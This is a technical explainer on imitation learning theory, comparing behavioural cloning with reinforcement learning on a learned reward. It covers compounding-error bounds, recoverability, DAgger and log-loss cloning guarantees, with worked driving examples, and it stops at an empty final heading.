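# Reinforcement learning from a learned reward versus behavioural cloning: performance bounds and compounding errors

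## The setting: copying an expert or optimising a learned reward

Imitation learning trains a system to act from the recorded behaviour of an expert, often because nobody can write down a good numerical score for the task. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, fits the expert's actions the way an image classifier fits labels. The main alternative is to fit a score, called a learned reward, to human data and then train the system by trial and error until it scores well. Engineers use both methods on robots and language models, often one after the other on the same model. Theorists have studied for more than fifteen years how far each method can fall short of the expert, and whether the shortfall grows faster than the length of the task.

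### States, actions and rewards

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action (the transitions), a reward for each state and action, and a horizon H, the number of decisions in one episode. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy for H steps produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions. Policies and transitions can both be random, so each policy has a probability distribution over trajectories, and J(π) is the average total reward under that distribution.

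For a car following a road, the state is the car's position in its lane, its heading and its speed, and the action is a steering angle. The transitions follow the laws of physics, with some randomness from wind and road surface. The reward might be 1 for every step the car stays in its lane. At ten decisions a second, a two-minute drive has H = 1,200 steps.

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the vocabulary at 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. The transition appends the chosen token to the text. The reward usually arrives all at once. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), the reward is zero for every token except the end-of-response marker, where it is the score of the whole response.

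Text can also be divided into actions in other ways. A textbook draft by Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), *Reinforcement Learning*, treats the next statement in a conversation as the action. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* by Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) treats the entire response as one action, which makes H = 1. This is possible because appending tokens is deterministic and the reward depends only on the finished text. The same model writing the same answer can therefore have a horizon of one or of several thousand, depending on what counts as an action, and this affects how to interpret any theorem whose guarantee worsens with H.

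The scale of the reward matters just as much. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, assume that the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and R. With dense rewards, each step can earn up to 1, so R = H. With sparse rewards, R stays constant however long the episode runs, as when a grader marks a mathematical answer right or wrong. A policy that ruins one episode in a hundred loses up to 12 points per episode on average on the 1,200-step drive, but only 0.01 on a 1,200-token answer worth one point. Most of the older theory assumed dense rewards, so some of the dependence on H in its bounds comes only from the scale of the reward.

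### The two training routes

Behavioural cloning takes n expert trajectories, with states and actions but no rewards, and returns a policy. From a class Π of candidate policies, it picks the one that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. This is equivalent to minimising the log loss, which is the sum of −log π(action | state) over all recorded steps. Training does not run the policy. For language models, the same objective is called supervised fine-tuning, and the demonstrations are responses written by people or by a stronger model.

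The reward route has two stages. The first fits a scoring function to data, which can be demonstrations, preferences or outcome labels. From demonstrations, inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that rates the expert above the learner. Preferences record which of two responses people think is better, and outcome labels record whether an attempt succeeded. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the current policy produces trajectories, the scoring function rates them, and an update makes the actions in highly rated trajectories more likely. After many rounds, the output is again a policy. Language-model developers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback when the data are preferences. On some tasks a program can check the answer directly, so there is no need to fit a reward.

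| Method | Data | Access during training | Counterpart in language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Demonstrations | None | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Interactive imitation | The expert's response to states the learner reaches | Environment and expert | On-policy distillation from a stronger model |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Demonstrations | Environment | Rare |
| Reinforcement learning on a preference or outcome reward | Comparisons, or right-or-wrong labels | Environment | Reinforcement learning fine-tuning |

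The table includes interactive imitation because much of the theory concerns it and because it is easy to confuse with the reward route. In both, the learner practises on its own trajectories, but interactive imitation also needs an expert available to say what it would have done in each state. For the car, this means a driver labelling the learner's mistakes. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, allowing the learner in inverse reinforcement learning to act in the environment or know its transitions, but not to query the expert.

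To practise, a car needs a simulator or a stretch of road where crashes do no harm, while a language model needs only computation, because its transitions are known exactly. This makes it easy to optimise a learned reward on text, but it doesn't explain why doing so should help. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that a reward fitted to a dataset can't hold more information about human wishes than the dataset did, and that text sampled from the learner adds none. So if two methods start from the same human data and the one that learns a reward first does better, the reason can't be extra information about what people want.

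### The performance gap and how to read a bound on it

The performance gap between the expert π* and the learner's final policy π̂ is J(π*) − J(π̂), where J measures performance on the true reward. Swamy (2026), in his thesis *Efficient Interactive Learning*, calls this the imitation gap, and others call it regret. The learner never sees the true reward, so a policy can do very well on a learned reward and still have a large gap. The expert need not be optimal, and a learner that does better than its expert has a negative gap.

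The gap also differs from the training error. A cloned driving policy might match the recorded steering angle 99.9% of the time on the expert's own drives and still leave the road when it controls the car. The robotics survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that success in operation depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the policy encounters.

An upper bound guarantees that the gap is at most the stated amount on every problem that satisfies the theorem's assumptions. The guarantee usually holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ, because the demonstrations might happen to be unrepresentative. A lower bound is an impossibility result, which shows that the gap is at least the stated amount on at least one problem. Some lower bounds apply only to a single algorithm, while others are much stronger because they apply to every algorithm with the same data and access.

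Upper bounds on the losses of two methods can't show which method is better. Suppose one theorem guarantees that cloning ends at most 40 points below the expert, and another guarantees at most 4 points for a reward method. Cloning might still lose only 1 point on every problem met in practice, or on every possible problem if the proof was loose. To show that the reward method is better on some problem, a theorist needs one where its guarantee applies and cloning provably loses more than 4 points.

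For years the literature compared an H² bound for behavioural cloning with a bound linear in H for interactive methods, and many readers concluded that interaction was inherently better. Foster and colleagues pointed out that the lower bound matching H² held for one version of cloning, which measures error by counting wrong actions, and did not rule out a better offline method. They then proved a stronger guarantee for cloning with the log loss.

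Some bounds start from a training error ε and convert it into a performance gap, while others start from the number of demonstrations n. Swamy proves that for methods that train only on the expert's states, a training error of ε can lead to a gap proportional to εH². This result doesn't cover how small ε gets with n demonstrations, and a method whose error converts into a larger gap could make up for it with a smaller ε.

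### The performance difference lemma

Almost every proof in this area uses one identity. At each state the learner reaches, the loss is how much reward would be lost if the learner chose this one action and the expert took over for the rest of the episode. The average of these losses, added up over the H steps, is exactly the performance gap. Agarwal and colleagues credit the identity to Sham Kakade and John Langford in 2002 and add that it was implicit in earlier work; Viano and colleagues trace it back to Ronald Howard in 1960.

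J(π*) − J(π̂) = Σₕ E[ V*ₕ(sₕ) − Q*ₕ(sₕ, aₕ) ], with h running from 1 to H and with sₕ, aₕ drawn by running π̂

Here V*ₕ(s) is the expected reward from step h onwards if the expert acts from state s, and Q*ₕ(s, a) is the same quantity if the action at step h is a and the expert acts afterwards.

In a two-step driving example, the car starts in its lane. Steering correctly earns 1 and keeps the car in the lane, while drifting earns 0 and puts it on the verge. The expert always steers correctly, and from the verge it could steer back and earn 0.5 for that step. The learner drifts 10% of the time when in the lane. It has not learned what to do on the verge and earns 0 there.

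The expert earns 2 in total. The learner earns 0.9 on average at the first step. At the second step, it is still in its lane with probability 0.9, and if so it earns 0.9 on average, which adds 0.81. Its expected total is 1.71, so the gap is 0.29.

We can now apply the lemma. At the first step, drifting lowers the best remaining total from 2 to 0.5, a loss of 1.5 even if the expert takes over. Drifting has probability 0.1, so this contributes 0.15. At the second step, the car is in its lane with probability 0.9 and drifts from there with probability 0.1, losing 1, which contributes 0.09. It is on the verge with probability 0.1, where the learner's action earns 0.5 less than the expert's would, which contributes 0.05. The three contributions sum to 0.29.

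The proof follows the same pattern, using drives in which the learner acts for the first k steps and the expert acts for the rest. The expected total is 2 when k = 0, 1.85 when k = 1, and 1.71 when k = 2. Moving the handover one step later changes the expected total by one term of the sum, and the terms add up to the whole difference between the expert's total and the learner's.

The expert never visits the verge, so its demonstrations can't show the learner how to get back, however many there are. A learner that practises on its own trajectories does reach the verge, and a reward that rates the verge badly encourages it to leave or to avoid drifting there.

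The identity also works with the roles exchanged. We follow the expert and, at each state it visits, compare its action with the learner's, assuming that the learner acts from then on. In the example this gives 0.19 at the first step and 0.10 at the second, which again add up to 0.29. This version suits cloning because it needs only states that appear in the demonstrations. But the reward lost through a mistake now depends on how badly the learner behaves afterwards, and under dense rewards a single early mistake can lose as much as H.

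### Distances between policies, and the size of a policy class

Bounds on cloning often use a distance between the expert's and learner's distributions over trajectories. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give the same event. The KL divergence of P from Q is the average of log(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P. Swapping P and Q can change it, and it is infinite if P can produce something that Q rules out. Cloning with the log loss minimises an estimate of the KL divergence with the expert as P, while on-policy distillation usually minimises it with the learner as P. The squared Hellinger distance sums (√P − √Q)² over all outcomes and lies between 0 and 2.

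In the two-step drive, the expert always produces the same trajectory, and the learner produces it with probability 0.81. Total variation is then 0.19, the KL divergence with the expert as P is 0.21, and the squared Hellinger distance is 0.20. The true gap is 0.29, and its upper bound, R times the total variation, is 2 × 0.19 = 0.38. The three distances are this close only because the expert is deterministic. If an expert instead picks between two lanes with equal probability and the learner splits 60 to 40, total variation is 0.10, the KL divergence is 0.02 and the squared Hellinger distance is 0.01, so a bound that looks tight in one distance can be weak in another.

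The remaining ingredient is log|Π|, where |Π| is the number of policies in the learner's class. The logarithm comes from a counting argument. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same state and belongs to Π, and that another policy in Π disagrees with it at least once in at least a fraction ε of episodes. The chance that this policy matches all n demonstrations is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below e^(−εn). There are at most |Π| such policies, so the chance that any of them matches all n demonstrations is at most |Π|e^(−εn). Setting this bound equal to δ gives ε = log(|Π|/δ)/n. For a fixed ε, each further demonstration reduces the bound by a constant factor, so doubling the number of policies requires only a fixed number of extra demonstrations.

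A bound with no explicit H may still grow with H if log|Π| does. If the car has 500 distinct states and three steering actions, and its policy uses the same table at every step, there are 3⁵⁰⁰ possible policies and log|Π| is about 549. With a separate table for each of 1,200 steps, log|Π| is about 659,000. The distinction between shared and separate parameters is central to the analysis by Foster and colleagues, who note that nearly all practical systems share parameters across steps, as a language model does when it applies the same weights at every position.

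The bounds' numerical values are of little use for large neural networks. A model with three billion parameters stored at 16 bits each has up to 2^(48 billion) settings, so this crude count puts log|Π| at around 33 billion, and the guarantee would be vacuous for any realistic number of demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues defend finite classes as a clean testbed that avoids stronger assumptions, such as linearity, which neural networks need not satisfy. Only the way the bounds scale with H, R and n might carry over to practice.

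## Why small imitation errors can grow with the square of the task length

An image classifier that mislabels one picture in a thousand makes about 100 errors on 100,000 pictures, because a wrong label has no effect on the next picture. A policy's mistake, however, changes the states the policy faces next. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed, with a proof of only a few lines, that this can make the loss from behavioural cloning grow with H² instead of H, where H is the task length.

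### Deriving the bound

Suppose the expert is deterministic and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the clone chooses a different action from the expert in a state taken from the expert's trajectories, and assume for now that ε is the same at every step.

If the expert and the clone start in the same state and face the same random events, such as gusts of wind, their runs are identical until the clone first picks a different action. Up to then the clone has seen only states that the expert also sees, so its chance of a mistake at each step is ε. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so the chance that the clone has left the expert's path by step t is at most εt.

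After the departure, the proof makes no attempt to predict what the clone does. In the worst case it earns 0 at every remaining step while the expert earns 1. The expected loss at step t is therefore at most εt, and adding up the steps gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ε(1 + 2 + … + H) = εH(H + 1)/2

which is about εH²/2. The usual statement of the bound is εH², twice as large, because it allows ε to be an average over the H steps. The errors might then all fall on the first step, where each one costs the whole episode.

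Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, derived the εH² bound by separating trajectories that contain a disagreement with the expert from those that don't. At most a fraction εH of trajectories contain a disagreement, and each of these loses at most H, the maximum total reward of an episode. One factor of H comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the reward at stake. If the total reward has range R, the same argument gives εHR.

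### A worked example

Suppose a task lasts H = 100 steps and the clone makes a mistake with probability ε = 0.001 at each step. It earns 1 per step until its first mistake and 0 from then on. The probability that it earns the reward at step t is therefore 0.999ᵗ, and summing over all 100 steps gives an expected total of 95.1. The expert earns 100, so the gap is 4.9, close to εH²/2 = 5. If each mistake lost only the reward for the step on which it happened, the expected gap would be εH = 0.1.

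This clone matches the expert exactly in about 90% of episodes. In the rest, it loses about half of the episode on average. In the table, ε stays at 0.001 while the task gets longer.

| H | Gap if the first mistake ends all reward | εH²/2 | Gap if each mistake costs one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 1,200 | 502 | 720 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 9,001 | 50,000 | 10 |

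Doubling the task from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the gap. On the two-minute drive of 1,200 steps, a clone that agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time loses 42% of the reward. The gap grows more slowly after that, because no policy can lose more than H. Once H exceeds 1/ε, here 1,000 steps, the bound εH² is larger than H and therefore uninformative.

### Why the bound is tight

The gap in expected reward between the clone and the expert can reach εH² in a task with only three states. In the start state, the right action gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state that gives 1 at every later step. The wrong action gives no reward and leads to a state that never gives any. Suppose the clone takes the wrong action at the start with probability εH and makes no other mistakes on the expert's path. Its error rate averaged over the H steps is ε, but it loses all H units of reward with probability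 εH, so the gap is εH². Therefore no smaller bound in terms of ε and H alone can hold for every problem.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) reports that Ross and Bagnell's own example has the same outcome. It also describes a 2006 example by Kääriäinen that is closer to text generation, in which a predictor learns to produce the next item of a sequence from the correct previous item but must use its own previous output at test time. For H = 100 and ε = 0.001, Kääriäinen's formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if the error rate stayed at its training level.

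The quadratic bound is tight only in a limited sense. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) explains that the ratio of the gap to the training error can be of order H², but that in Ross and Bagnell's example the learner needs only one demonstration to match the expert. The example therefore shows how large the gap can be for a given ε, but not how large ε has to be after n demonstrations.

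### The discounted version

Many papers study tasks with no fixed end and multiply the reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1, so that later rewards count less. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which acts as an effective horizon and equals 100 steps when γ = 0.99.

Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, extended the cloning bound to this setting. If each step's reward lies between −r and r, their proof gives

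J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2rε/(1 − γ)²

where J is now the discounted total. Here ε is the average total variation between the expert's and the clone's action probabilities on the expert's states, with early steps weighted more heavily. For deterministic policies it is just the chance of disagreement.

A disagreement of size ε between the clone and the expert can shift the distribution of visited states by up to γε/(1 − γ), because a clone that leaves the expert's path may not return to it. Adding the difference in actions brings the total shift to at most ε/(1 − γ). Each unit of shift can lower the reward by up to 2r/(1 − γ), so the total loss is at most 2rε/(1 − γ)², which grows with the square of the effective task length, 1/(1 − γ).

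Xu and colleagues instead state their main theorem in terms of the KL divergence. This bound contains the square root of the divergence and can be much looser. In their three-state example, the two final states give rewards of 1 and −1 per step, and the expert chooses the better one 90% of the time and the clone 85%. With γ = 0.99, the expert's total reward is 79.2 and the clone's is 69.3, a gap of 9.9. The total-variation bound on this gap is 10. The KL bound is about 295, although no two policies in this task can differ by more than 198. Xu and colleagues use the example to argue that the quadratic factor is unavoidable. It is good evidence of this for the total-variation bound, but it doesn't show that the KL bound is tight.

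### What the bound takes for granted

The training error ε measures the clone's error only on the expert's states. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) uses the standard term covariate shift for the mismatch between those states and the ones the clone reaches when it acts. In the worked example, two clones with the same ε have gaps of 4.9 and 0.1, and no measurement on the expert's data can distinguish them.

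In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) describes a racing game in which a clone trained to steer from screen images kept driving off the track. He rules out the usual explanations for failure in supervised learning. The policy class wasn't too simple, because a linear model was adequate for the task. The clone wasn't overfitting, because its error on held-out data was close to its training error. A very large training set didn't help either.

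The proof assumes the worst case whenever the clone leaves the expert's path. A real clone may generalise sensibly to a state slightly to the left of anything in the data, which would make the bound far too pessimistic. The bound also counts all disagreements with the expert equally, though some do no harm. Syed and Schapire point out that an optimal expert might choose at random between two equally good actions, so a deterministic clone would disagree with it half the time without earning less reward.

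*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which copying the expert more accurately is the worse choice. The task has three rows, and the learner earns reward for staying in the top two. The expert always stays in the middle row. Suppose the learner's policy mistakenly moves down a row with probability εH at the second step, then goes straight from the third step on. At the first step, a clone goes straight, like the expert, and loses εH(H − 1) reward on average, which is 9.9 for the numbers above. Moving up first would lose nothing, because the mistake at the second step could then only drop the learner into the middle row. But the clone's training objective penalises moving up just as much as moving down.

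The remaining assumption is that reward is dense. If the only reward is one point for a correct final answer, R = 1 and the bound is εH, which grows only linearly. Long answers can still be fragile. With ε = 0.001, a 1,200-token answer has a 70% chance of containing at least one disagreement, and the clone would fail that often if every disagreement ruined the answer. Foster and colleagues avoid converting single-step errors into trajectory errors by using the log loss to bound the error on whole trajectories directly.

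### When mistakes can be undone

The derivation counts a loss at every step after the clone's first mistake, which overstates the gap if the clone can get back to the expert's path. Bagnell suggests reading the horizon in these bounds as how long one mistake can do damage, which may be far shorter than the task. If the clone always returned to the expert's path within k steps, whatever actions it took, the gap would be at most roughly εHk.

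Whether the learner recovers from a mistake usually depends on what it does next, so theorists ask whether the expert could recover. The recoverability μ is the most total reward that a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards. In the notation of the performance difference lemma, it is the largest possible value of V*ₕ(s) − Q*ₕ(s, a). μ is small on an empty road, where a good driver who drifts out of the lane loses only a moment's reward, but it can be as large as H beside a cliff.

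The lemma turns μ into a bound in one step. The gap is the sum of V*ₕ(s) − Q*ₕ(s, a) over the states the learner visits. Each term is zero when the learner agrees with the expert and at most μ when it doesn't, so

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ μHε′

where ε′ is the learner's rate of disagreement on its own states. In the two-step drive of the previous section, the worst single action costs 1.5, and the learner makes 0.29 wrong choices per drive on average. The bound is 1.5 × 0.29 = 0.435, and the true gap was 0.29.

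Errors can still compound under behavioural cloning when μ is small. In the 100-step example, suppose the clone gets zero reward because it is stuck on the verge, where the expert would steer straight back and earn the full reward for that step. A wrong action now loses only 1 if the expert takes over, so μ = 1. The clone has never seen the verge and steers wrongly there every time, so it still loses 4.9. Its error rate is 0.001 on the expert's states but about ε′ = 0.049 on its own, and μHε′ = 1 × 100 × 0.049 = 4.9. If the clone could learn to make errors only 0.1% of the time on the verge too, the gap would fall to 0.1.

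Ross and colleagues show that μ stays bounded as H grows if the expert returns to its usual states within a few steps after a mistake. For example, if the effect of a mistake shrinks by a tenth at each step, μ is on the order of ten however long the task is.

### DAgger

The most direct way to reduce ε′ is interactive imitation, in which the expert labels the states the learner reaches. Ross and Bagnell's early method trained a separate policy for every step. To train the policy for step t, it ran the learned policies for the first t − 1 steps, then let the expert take over and learned from the expert's action at step t. Each policy is therefore tested on the same distribution of states it was trained on. But a 1,200-step drive would require training 1,200 policies one after another.

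Ross and colleagues replaced this with DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which trains a single policy in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recorded states and actions, as in behavioural cloning.
2. The learner performs the task. For every state it visits, the expert says what it would have done. The training set records this label, but the learner's own action is the one carried out.
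3. The new examples join all the earlier ones, and the learner trains again on the whole set.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for N rounds, and the policy that does best in validation is the output.

In an optional variant of DAgger, the expert takes some of the actions in the early rounds, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with states that a better one would never visit. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes DAgger as behavioural cloning with an interactive loop for collecting data. DAgger uses no reward, and it improves on cloning because the expert labels the states the learner itself visits. The difference between H² for cloning and μH for DAgger is therefore not evidence that learning a reward helps.

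The guarantee has to deal with a moving target, because each policy trains on the states that earlier policies visited and then visits slightly different ones. Let ε_N be the lowest average error that any single policy in Π could achieve on the states from all N rounds. Training on all the data so far is an instance of a no-regret method, meaning one whose average error over the rounds exceeds ε_N by an amount that shrinks to zero as N grows. This works because each new round is a smaller and smaller share of the dataset, so the policy changes less and less. The best policy in the sequence is at least as good as the average one, so its error on its own states is at most ε_N plus the excess. Putting this into the recoverability bound gives

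J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ μHε_N + a constant

after a number of rounds of order μH, ignoring logarithms. This assumes unlimited trajectories in each round. With only a few per round, the proof needs of order μ²H² rounds. It also requires a strongly convex training loss, which rules out most neural networks, though Bagnell reports that the method works well outside the conditions of the theorem.

The error ε_N differs from the ε in the cloning bound because DAgger requires one policy to be right on both the expert's states and those of every earlier learner, which may be harder. If no policy in Π can do this, ε_N is large and the linear bound guarantees little. Bagnell describes a drone trained with DAgger that flew between trees nearly as well as a human pilot. It would sometimes dodge a tree, lose sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding another. More labels couldn't fix this because the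 policy had no memory.

The guarantee also weakens as μ grows, and becomes quadratic again when μ is close to H. Rajaraman and colleagues note that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid the H² dependence merely by querying the expert. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, argue that recoverability often fails in tasks where a single error is dangerous. They add that human experts have to label states without controlling the vehicle, which is unsafe and can make the labels worse.

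In their alternative, the expert takes over only when the learner's intended action would cost more than a threshold p. The gap is then at most pH + qεH², where q is the fraction of steps on which the expert intervenes. Setting p = 0 makes q = 1 and recovers the cloning bound. A higher threshold allows more small mistakes but reduces q. The gain is large if costly actions are rare, so the method replaces a condition on every action with one on how often costly actions occur.

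### What DAgger changed in practice

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a human expert and a linear controller that steered five times a second. The track floats in space, so steering errors make the kart fall off. According to Bagnell, the ordinary behavioural clone fell three to four times a lap, and extra laps by the expert didn't reduce the number, because they all looked alike and contained no recoveries. DAgger collected one lap of about 1,000 examples per round. It almost never fell after 5 rounds, and never after 15. The theoretical requirement of at least on the order of 1,000 rounds was therefore very pessimistic here.

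In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The clone often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from some distance away, so the data contained no example of what to do right next to one. DAgger's learner also got stuck in the early rounds, but it received expert labels for those states and learned to get out. It travelled about 3,000 units per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300, while the clone stopped improving at a much shorter distance.

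The third test was handwriting recognition, in which the learner reads a word one character at a time and uses its previous guess to help with the next. Reading each character separately gave 82% accuracy. Using the previous character as well, and always supplying the correct one in training, gave 83.6%, and DAgger raised this to 85.5%. The benefit is much smaller than in the games because a wrong guess alters only a small part of the next input, and the learner can still use the image of the next character to read it correctly.

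These experiments support the explanation that the clone fails because it lacks examples of recovery. They are weaker evidence for the H² rate, since Ross and colleagues varied the amount of training data, not the length of the task. The kart also goes back to the centre of the track after each fall, which limits the effect of any one mistake.

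## When behavioural cloning avoids compounding errors

Before 2024, theorists usually turned the εH² bound into a guarantee for n demonstrations by combining two results. A clone that minimises the number of wrong actions on n demonstrations has a per-step error ε of order log|Π|/n, and an error of ε can reduce the return by up to εHR. Together these give a gap of order HR·log|Π|/n, which is quadratic in H when reward is dense. Foster and colleagues accept that each result is tight for some problem, but they prove that no problem makes both tight at once if the expert is deterministic, its policy belongs to Π, and the clone minimises the log loss.

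Two clones with ε = 0.001 can lose very different amounts on a 100-step drive. The first steers perfectly except in fog, where it is wrong at every step, and one drive in 1,000 is foggy. It loses 100 points on a foggy drive, or 0.1 on average, so its errors don't compound. The second clone's mistakes are scattered over all drives. About one drive in ten contains a mistake, and the clone loses every point from then on, which averages 4.9 points per drive. But the second clone's errors are easier to detect. Among 50 demonstrations, there is a better than 99% chance that at least one contradicts the second clone, and a 95% chance that none is foggy, which would leave the first clone's errors undetected. Errors scattered widely enough to compound soon show up in the data, and training removes them.

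### Cloning as maximum likelihood

The probability that a policy π produces a trajectory is the product of the start state's probability, the transition probabilities, and π(action | state) at every step. Only the π(action | state) factors depend on the policy, so the policy with the lowest log loss is also the one that makes the n recorded trajectories most probable. Cloning with the log loss is therefore maximum likelihood estimation in which each whole trajectory is one observation, so there are n observations regardless of how many steps the trajectories contain.

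Let D² be the squared Hellinger distance between the clone's and the expert's distributions over trajectories. If the expert's policy belongs to Π, then with probability at least 1 − δ

D² ≤ 2·log(|Π|/δ)/n

The proof resembles the counting argument for log|Π|. For any candidate policy, consider the ratio of a demonstration's probability under the candidate to its probability under the expert's policy. By the definition of the distance, the square root of this ratio has mean 1 − D²/2 over the expert's trajectories. For n independent demonstrations, the product of the square roots has mean (1 − D²/2)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nD²/2). Minimising the log loss can select the candidate over the expert's policy only if this product is at least 1, which by Markov's inequality has probability at most e^(−nD²/2). Summing over the candidates, the probability of selecting any at distance D² or more is at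 most |Π|e^(−nD²/2). Setting this equal to δ and solving for D² gives the bound.

The theorem is older than its use in imitation learning, and *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) credits it to van de Geer and Zhang. The choice of distance matters because the KL divergence can be infinite. According to Foster and colleagues, an earlier analysis by Tiapkin and colleagues used the KL divergence, required every action to have a minimum probability, and gave a bound that grew linearly with H.

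### From trajectories to reward

Let ρ be the chance that the clone and the expert disagree at least once in an episode. We could measure it by running the expert, drawing an action from the clone in every state the expert visits, and checking whether any differs from the expert's action in that state.

As in Syed and Schapire's argument, the clone loses reward only in episodes with a disagreement, and at most R in each, so the gap is at most Rρ. In the H = 100 example, ρ = 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095, so the gap is at most 9.5. The older bound, εHR, is 10, so this step alone barely tightens the bound.

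The value of ρ is the same whichever policy is in control. The probability of following a given trajectory with agreement at every step is the product of the transition probabilities and, at each step, π*(action | state) × π̂(action | state). Swapping the two policies doesn't change this product, so summing over all trajectories gives the same chance of complete agreement on the clone's states as on the expert's. The number of mistakes can differ, however. When the clone got stuck on the verge, it made 0.1 mistakes per episode on the expert's states and 4.9 on its own, although 9.5% of episodes contained at least one mistake in both cases. Covariate shift affects what happens after the first disagreement, and ρ doesn't depend on anything after that point.

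The last step is to show that ρ is at most D². For each expert trajectory, let q be the probability that the clone would pick the expert's action in every state along it. The average of q over expert trajectories is 1 − ρ. Because the expert is deterministic, D² equals 2 minus twice the average of √q. The average of a square root is at most the square root of the average, so the average of √q is at most √(1 − ρ), which is at most 1 − ρ/2. Therefore D² ≥ ρ. In the example, D² is 0.098 and ρ is 0.095.

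Foster and colleagues take a different route and prove only that ρ ≤ 4D², so their published constants are larger than necessary:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 4R·D² ≤ 8R·log(2|Π|/δ)/n

The horizon now appears only through R and |Π|. Squaring the distance also matters. It is immediate that the gap is at most R times the total variation, but total variation can be of the same order as the unsquared distance D, so this bound would guarantee only a gap of order R√(log|Π|/n), which shrinks much more slowly with more demonstrations.

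If the 500-state car uses one steering table for all steps, log|Π| is 549. The new bound then requires about 88,000 demonstrations, however long the drive, to guarantee with 95% confidence that the clone loses at most 5% of the maximum reward. The older bound, even with its unstated constant set to 1, requires about 13 million for a drive of 1,200 steps, and that number doubles if the drive is twice as long.

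This is consistent with the εH² bound, which holds for any given ε. If the clone's mistakes are scattered, n demonstrations reduce its per-step error to order log|Π|/(nH), which cancels the extra factor of H.

### How much the loss function matters

The improvement comes mostly from the analysis, not from the log loss. Suppose the expert and all the candidate policies are deterministic and Π contains the expert's policy. That policy makes no errors on the data, so a clone that minimises the number of wrong actions makes none either. The counting argument then bounds ρ directly by log(|Π|/δ)/n. Foster and colleagues prove that in this case the older method also has a gap of order R·log|Π|/n.

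They see an advantage for the log loss when training stops short of the minimum. If the rate of wrong actions is ε above the minimum, the gap can be as large as RHε, while an excess of ε in the log loss adds only about Rε. However, the first ε is an average per step, and the second is a sum over the whole trajectory. An excess log loss of ε at every step adds up to Hε, which brings back the factor of H. So for a long text, this guarantee requires a low total loss, not just a low average loss per token. A clearer advantage of the log loss is that it also works when the expert's policy is stochastic.

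### Shared and separate parameters

Let L be the logarithm of the number of candidate rules for choosing an action at a single step. Then log|Π| = L if the policy uses the same rule at every step, and log|Π| = HL if it learns a separate rule for each step. Substituting these values into the bounds of Foster and colleagues gives the table below, which omits constants, logarithmic factors and smaller terms.

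| Expert | Reward | Gap with shared parameters | Gap with separate parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Sparse (R = 1) | L/n | HL/n |
| Deterministic | Dense (R = H) | HL/n | H²L/n |
| Stochastic, worst case | Sparse (R = 1) | √(L/n) | √(HL/n) |
| Stochastic, worst case | Dense (R = H) | H√(L/n) | H√(HL/n) |

*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) extends log-loss cloning to continuous actions and quotes the two dense-reward entries for shared parameters as the rates for comparison.

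With a deterministic expert, the H² dependence returns only if reward is dense and each step has its own parameters. The car then has 600,000 table entries to learn instead of 500. An entry for step 700 stays arbitrary if no demonstration visited its state at that step, even if a thousand demonstrations visited the same state at step 699. Each of the 1,200 steps is a new chance to reach an unfilled entry, and in the worst case the car loses all the remaining reward at the first one. Rajaraman and colleagues had already shown in 2020 that no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can avoid H² in this case.

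Interaction helps there. Foster and colleagues analyse a version of DAgger with the log loss and obtain a gap of order μHL/n, whether or not the steps share parameters. With separate parameters and dense reward, this is smaller than the cloning bound by a factor of H/μ, which is 1,200 for the car if μ = 1. With shared parameters, the two bounds are equal at μ = 1, and DAgger's is smaller only if a wrong action reduces the total reward by less than one step's worth. The earlier theory of a quadratic penalty for cloning was therefore right about separate parameters, but practical systems hardly ever use them.

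Sharing parameters doesn't always make log|Π| independent of H. A neural network has continuous weights, so Π is infinite, and the proof has to replace it with a finite set that contains a close approximation to every policy in Π. An error of ε/H per step can add up to ε over a trajectory, so longer tasks need a finer approximation. For a policy with d parameters that computes action probabilities from a weighted sum of features, the finer approximation adds only a factor of log H. For richer classes, Foster and colleagues warn that the added factor can grow as a power of H. A longer task may also need a more complicated policy, which increases log|Π| in a way the table doesn't show.

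### Experts that act at random

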